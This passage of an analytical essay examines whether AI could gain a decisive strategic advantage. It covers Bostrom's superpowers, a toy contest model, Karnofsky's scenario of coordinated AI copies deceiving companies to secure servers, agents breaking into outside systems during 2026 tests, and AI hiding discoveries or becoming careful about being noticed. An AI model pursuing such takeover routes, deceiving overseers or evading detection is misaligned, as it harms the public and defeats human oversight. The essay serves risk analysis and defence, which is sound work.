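The other forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues cite vary widely. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Those answers predate most of the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI described above, so they may be out of date. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who doubts that better software alone could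 cause an explosion, argued for much longer timelines in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Ord advises caution with time horizons in particular, because a system's time horizon would become infinite if it stopped making mistakes on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests. That system might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas, and another system might do the same work with far less compute. So even if a forecast based on time horizons is right about when AI will replace programmers, it can be wrong about when AI will replace the people who decide what to program.

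Genewein and colleagues list frictions such as diminishing returns, a shortage of good data, and the possibility that today's methods will reach their natural limits by 2030. They write that nobody knows when these will start to matter, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. They also show how much growth could happen without any explosion. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and software becomes about three times as efficient. Together these multiply the effective compute available for AI by more than ten a year. If the trend lasted until 2036, effective compute would be ten billion times what it is now, although spending, at least, can't keep growing at that rate for long.

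### Does skill at AI research carry over?

An AI that became vastly better at improving AI software might not become better at much else. The feedback loop needs only the skills that AI research uses, and the easiest of these to improve are the ones with a quick, clear test of success. A program can make training cheaper by trying a thousand methods and keeping whichever works, but it can't experiment that way with running a health service.

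Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones doing so. They think this is the more likely outcome in the near term, with fast progress in software, mathematics and games but slow progress in messier fields. The AI results in mathematics in 2026 fit this pattern, but they would also fit the early stages of a broader advance.

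Ord reaches a similar conclusion from his equations. The *A* in the growth model measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour, not its intelligence. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. He argues that even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce a system that excels where no such check exists. He still regards the model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that was the better use of their time.

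Chalmers had left open whether *G* and *H* go together. He suggested that *G* needn't bring *H* directly, as long as it brings the ability to build systems that have *H*. A superb AI designer that knew nothing about medicine might still design an AI that learned medicine well. Cunningham and colleagues allow for something like this when they imagine a narrow system that discovers how to make AI learn from very few examples. Such a discovery would help in the fields where data are scarce and tests are slow.

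The link is plausible, but a designer still has to find out whether its design works. An AI that builds a medical AI has to learn whether patients get better. It could learn part of this from existing records and simulations, but it would have to get the rest from hospitals, only as fast as patients recover or die.

A system that already met one of the broad definitions would be in a stronger position, because it would start out ahead of people at medicine and management as well as AI research. But its abilities might not improve at the same rate afterwards. Ten years later, it might be a million times more efficient at proving theorems but only slightly better at running a hospital than when it first beat the best human manager.

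## Whether superiority at strategic tasks restores decisive advantage

A system that was vastly better than people at proving theorems but only slightly better at running hospitals would probably be no threat to a government that wanted to turn it off. Superiority at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers is more worrying. Writers who expect AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination, usually single out such tasks. They argue that a system far better than people at these tasks would win a conflict with them.

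### Choosing tasks for their effect

Bostrom's six cognitive superpowers, listed earlier, are all strategic tasks. The second column of the table, which follows the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, shows how an AI trying to take over the world might use each one. The tests in the third column are invented examples of how someone could measure the same skills without mentioning power.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | A test that doesn't mention power |
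|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | making itself more intelligent | design a better training method than the best research team, using the same chips |
| Strategizing | reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | win war games against experienced officers who have equal forces |
| Social manipulation | escaping control, gaining support | persuade more strangers than professional salespeople do |
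| Hacking | stealing money and hardware, escaping control | find more flaws in a program than the best security team |
| Technology research | creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | design a better battery than the best laboratory, using the same equipment |
| Economic productivity | paying for the takeover | earn more than the best investors from the same starting sum |

An AI could pass all six tests and still have no power, because passing them doesn't provide troops, money or access. Bostrom's term "superpower" also means more than passing a test, because calling a skill a superpower assumes that the AI is ahead of other nearby agents at it. An AI could therefore lose its hacking superpower without getting any worse at hacking, if other people's AI caught up.

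Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets a lower threshold. A system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when performed at advanced levels. His examples are much like Bostrom's: scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system needn't be superhuman at every one of these tasks, or at anything else. To be dangerous in the way that concerns Carlsmith, it must also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what it would gain by having power over people.

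The clause about power is ambiguous. If it only explains how Carlsmith chose the tasks, a tester can ignore it and check whether the system beats the best humans at hacking. But it could also mean that a system has advanced capability only if its own performance would give it significant power. In that case, systems with advanced capability can gain power by definition, and no hacking test could show that a system has that capability.

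*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premise without the clause, as the claim that some systems will perform "many important tasks at or above human level". This avoids the circularity, but delivering babies is also an important task, and nobody expects a system to seize power because it does that better than humans.

Choosing a task because we suspect that it leads to power isn't circular, as long as we first name the task and describe it without referring to its effects, and then give evidence for those effects. Meteorologists similarly define hurricanes without referring to the floods they cause.

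Carlsmith mostly does this. He lists the tasks at the start, and several steps later has a separate premise about whether AI systems that sought power would get enough of it to disempower humanity. He calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". He also points out that the power a skill brings can change quickly. Hacking brings a lot of power when most software has many vulnerabilities, and much less once defenders have used AI to fix them.

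### A simple model of a contest

A system that is superhuman at strategic tasks needs several other things before it has a decisive advantage:

- Its margin has to be large enough to matter. Carlsmith warns that being better than people is very different from being able to do anything at all.
- It needs resources such as computers, money and equipment, and access to the systems it wants to control.
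- It has to stay ahead of opponents who also use AI.
- Its lead has to last long enough for it to act.
- If it consists of many copies, they have to work together.

A simple model shows how some of these interact. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Suppose that each side's strength is its skill multiplied by its resources, and that its chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

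chance that the AI wins = (*s* × *r*) / (*s* × *r* + *S* × *R*),

where *s* and *r* are the AI's skill and resources, and *S* and *R* are its opponents'. The opponents' skill is 1 unless they have AI of their own, and the two sides' resources add up to 100%.

| AI's skill | AI's resources | Opponents' skill | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 50% |
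| 100 | 1% | 5 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 67% |
| 100 | 10% | 5 | 69% |

An AI ten times as skilled as everyone else would pass almost any task-based definition of superintelligence, but with 1% of the resources it would lose ten times out of eleven. With the same 1%, an AI a hundred times as skilled has an even chance of winning, but less than an even chance if its opponents have AI that makes them five times as effective. The last two rows show that getting ten times the resources helps about as much as becoming ten times as skilled. People have much more control over an AI's resources than over how skilled it might become, because they own nearly all the computers and factories.

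The model gives skill the same weight in every kind of contest, which is unrealistic. In tic-tac-toe, extra skill hardly matters once both sides play competently, and in chess, a weaker player who starts with enough extra pieces can beat a far better one. If we replace each side's skill with its square root, the AI with 100 times the skill and 1% of the resources wins 9% of the time instead of 50%. If we square skill instead, the AI wins 99% of the time. Nobody knows which version is closer to a struggle for control of the world, so we can't use the formula to predict whether a superhuman strategist would win.

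It also covers only one contest. An AI with a 17% chance of winning each time would win at least once in ten independent attempts 84% of the time, if failures had no consequences. If people shut it down after the first failure, its chance of ever winning would be only 17%. The ability to detect a failed attempt and respond to it could therefore matter more than a moderate change in either side's skill.

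People have already had some practice at this with AI agents. In 2026, agents belonging to several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent one such attack, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for early cases in which fairly weak systems seek power and people correct them. He thinks they would be valuable evidence, but expects fewer of them as AI improves, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people would notice. A year with few warning shots might mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that their systems had become more careful about being noticed.

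### The argument from human dominance

Bostrom expects intelligence to bring power mainly because of human history. People dominate the planet although many animals are stronger, and he credits the human brain, which made complex societies and technology possible. In his 2014 book he adds that our mental abilities are only slightly greater than those of other animals. He reasons that if such a small difference had such a large effect, a much greater intelligence would have extreme power.

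A reading-group participant objected in *Superintelligence 8* that accumulated culture may deserve more credit than general intelligence for humans' power over other animals. Carlsmith's simpler counterexample is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He also notes that an uneducated person alone in the wild might well do worse than a chimpanzee, and that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will make many of the decisions about how to build and use AI.

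These objections weaken the analogy but don't remove the worry. An AI wouldn't have to build a culture from nothing, as early humans did, because it would start with ours. The example of chimpanzees and mice shows only that an intelligence gap is sometimes too small or of the wrong kind to give the more intelligent side control.

An AI with one of the superpowers on Bostrom's list might be able to acquire the others. The reading group suggested that a superb manipulator could get human researchers to improve it, and that a superb hacker could steal the money to pay them. New technology could also be a source of income. If one superpower can lead to the others, superiority at a single strategic task might be enough for a decisive advantage.

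Each of these conversions takes time, though, and gives other people a chance to notice. Carlsmith points out that developing technology can require laboratories, workers and experiments, and that large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide. A hacker can steal only what security at the time allows, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. An AI that needs wealth to become dangerous would have to get past banks, tax authorities and competitors to acquire it.

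People might also hand over the resources themselves. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans and keeping them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees design vaccines and political campaigns in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about people and would seize power if it got them more food. When a pandemic broke out, people would find it very hard not to use them. Politicians who refused their help would lose elections to those who accepted it. Another participant in the reading group worried about a system that is superhuman only at war or finance and works inside a national military or a hedge fund, where its owners would protect it.

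Institutions can limit an AI's access, as banks limit what their employees can do with customers' money. The best reply to the claim that they will is that they also compete with one another, and an AI with access is usually more useful than one without it. In the model, raising the AI's share of resources from 1% to 10% raises its chance of winning from 17% to 69%, with no change in its skill.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

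Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He assumes that AI systems with roughly human abilities are all working together to overthrow us, and sets aside why they might want to.

Karnofsky's numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose that around 2036 someone trains the first AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do remotely. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used to train this one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their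 numbers might soon reach the billions.

If both sides had equal skill and labour were the only resource, a population 5–10% as large as its opponents' would win the contest in the model only 5–9% of the time. Karnofsky calls the first few hundred million copies a starting point, so most of his argument depends on their growth. But labour is not the only resource, and at the start people would own all the land, weapons and power stations, as well as the buildings that house the copies.

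Karnofsky considers the obvious response of turning off the servers. He thinks the AIs would behave well and grow in number until they had secured servers that people couldn't shut down. To do this, they might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or deceive a company into believing that its servers were busy with its own work. They could then earn money, develop weapons and take control of robots. He admits that this is speculative, but says his argument doesn't depend on any particular plan working, because hundreds of millions of skilled minds would look for others that did.

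That is reasonable as a warning, but an unspecified plan is hard to assess. The number of minds looking for a plan doesn't show that a good one exists, or that people wouldn't discover it. Some of them would be using AI to look for it.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the AIs cooperate. Karnofsky makes this explicit when he answers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and will keep one another in check. He replies that if the AIs side with one another and share goals that people don't, all that matters is how the AIs as a group compare with people.

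In the last row of the table, AIs with 10% of the resources win 69% of the time. If only a tenth of those AIs attack and the rest do nothing, the attackers' chance of winning falls to 18%, or to 7% if the rest defend people. Coordination therefore makes as much difference in this example as a large change in skill.

AIs might coordinate better or worse than people do. Carlsmith thinks that copies of one system may share information and act together much better than human groups do, and that even AIs with different objectives might combine against people. He also expects some of them to compete. Copies of one model probably have the same flaws in their goals, so if one would join an attack, the others might too. But they would still need to communicate without being caught, and a message asking other copies to join would expose the plan if any recipient reported it. Models from rival companies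 are less likely to share goals, unless the companies' training methods all fail in similar ways.

### How long a lead lasts

A developer or an AI with a unique capability keeps that advantage only until others get the capability too. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how long that takes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on a general index with those of earlier closed models, which are available only through their developers. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

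The lag is somewhat longer for hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. By October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months, so it may have stopped shrinking.

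These abilities also become cheap as they spread. On tasks that both models always solved, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the closed model AISI compared it with cost $12.50.

The gap may be wider than these figures show. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't practise for, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest closed models. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything. But doubling the longest recent estimate still gives a lead of little more than a year.

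Whether a few months is a short lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If an explosion in AI research made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate. Rivals three months behind would then be much further behind in ability than they would be today.

The spread of AI makes it harder for any one developer to dominate the rest, but it also gives dangerous abilities to more people, some of whom will be careless or malicious. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw it once people have copied it. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers have anything as good. An August 2026 open letter whose signatories included OpenAI and Anthropic used the term "defenders' window" for the same idea, Insurance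 Journal reported.

AISI's tests measure an attacker's skill at a task, not who would win when both sides have AI. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results could be very different against a company whose own AI constantly monitors its network.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In late 2026, AI companies obtained the kind of secret that figures in many takeover stories. On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been present in the underlying mathematics. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer American "post-quantum" standards don't share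 them because they rest on different mathematics.

Earlier results had been less serious. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Within a few months, people working with AI had found flaws in schemes that protect the internet.

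This is strong evidence that AI can be far ahead of people at a strategically important task, but weaker evidence that such a lead is decisive. Cryptographers earn their reputations by breaking one another's systems, so these weaknesses had survived close attention from experts. But a weakness in a cipher is useful only to someone who can intercept the messages, has the computing power to exploit it, and acts on what they learn. The Allies still needed armies to win the Second World War, even though they could read much of Germany's encrypted radio traffic.

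Both companies found weaknesses, so if either had wanted to keep its findings secret, they might not have stayed secret for long. But the companies are withholding the exact dates, so we can't tell whether the discoveries were days or months apart. They also haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

The defence was unusually well prepared, because replacement standards already existed and the companies told the US government before they told the public. On December 2, the government urged organisations to switch to the new standards faster, and eight large technology companies supported that request in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that keep their models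 from helping others develop such attacks.

The race between attackers and defenders may still be close. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, models as capable as the best ones released in December 2026 will be freely available between April and July 2027. Defenders probably have longer than that, because the models that found the weaknesses hadn't been released. But a hospital or a small bank may need years to replace its cryptography, and attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

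In this case people learned of the weaknesses and chose to report them. An AI acting on its own might have kept quiet, and the switch would have continued at its old pace. This supports Carlsmith's point that secrecy matters as much as skill. It also suggests that a practical defence is to have several AI systems from different developers look for the same weaknesses, so that no single system can hide what it finds.

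### Catastrophe without domination

A decisive strategic advantage is very hard to gain, and an AI might do terrible harm without one. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require being safe from later attacks, so it can be much harder than destruction. For example, an AI could destroy civilisation, along with the power stations it ran on, without ever achieving domination.

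Carlsmith drops the requirement that a single winner dominate everyone. He observes that chimpanzees have no power over their future even though no one person or country rules the world. Many AI systems might compete with one another and still leave people with as little influence as chimpanzees have now. He thinks this could happen without an intelligence explosion. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

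This makes the danger easier to reach, but it also makes some of the evidence about leads less relevant. A lag of only three months between developers suggests that rivals could keep one company's AI from ruling the world. That is no reassurance if every company's AI ends up seeking power, because the rivals' AIs would then be a threat too.

An AI's willingness to fight may also differ from ours. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that much of what stops people from exploiting a decisive advantage doesn't apply to AI. Most people, for instance, wouldn't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has no reason to share this caution. If it controls 1% of the world's resources, a 17% chance of getting the rest is worth far more to it than keeping what it has. It might therefore start a war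 it would probably lose, and people would suffer the damage even if they won.
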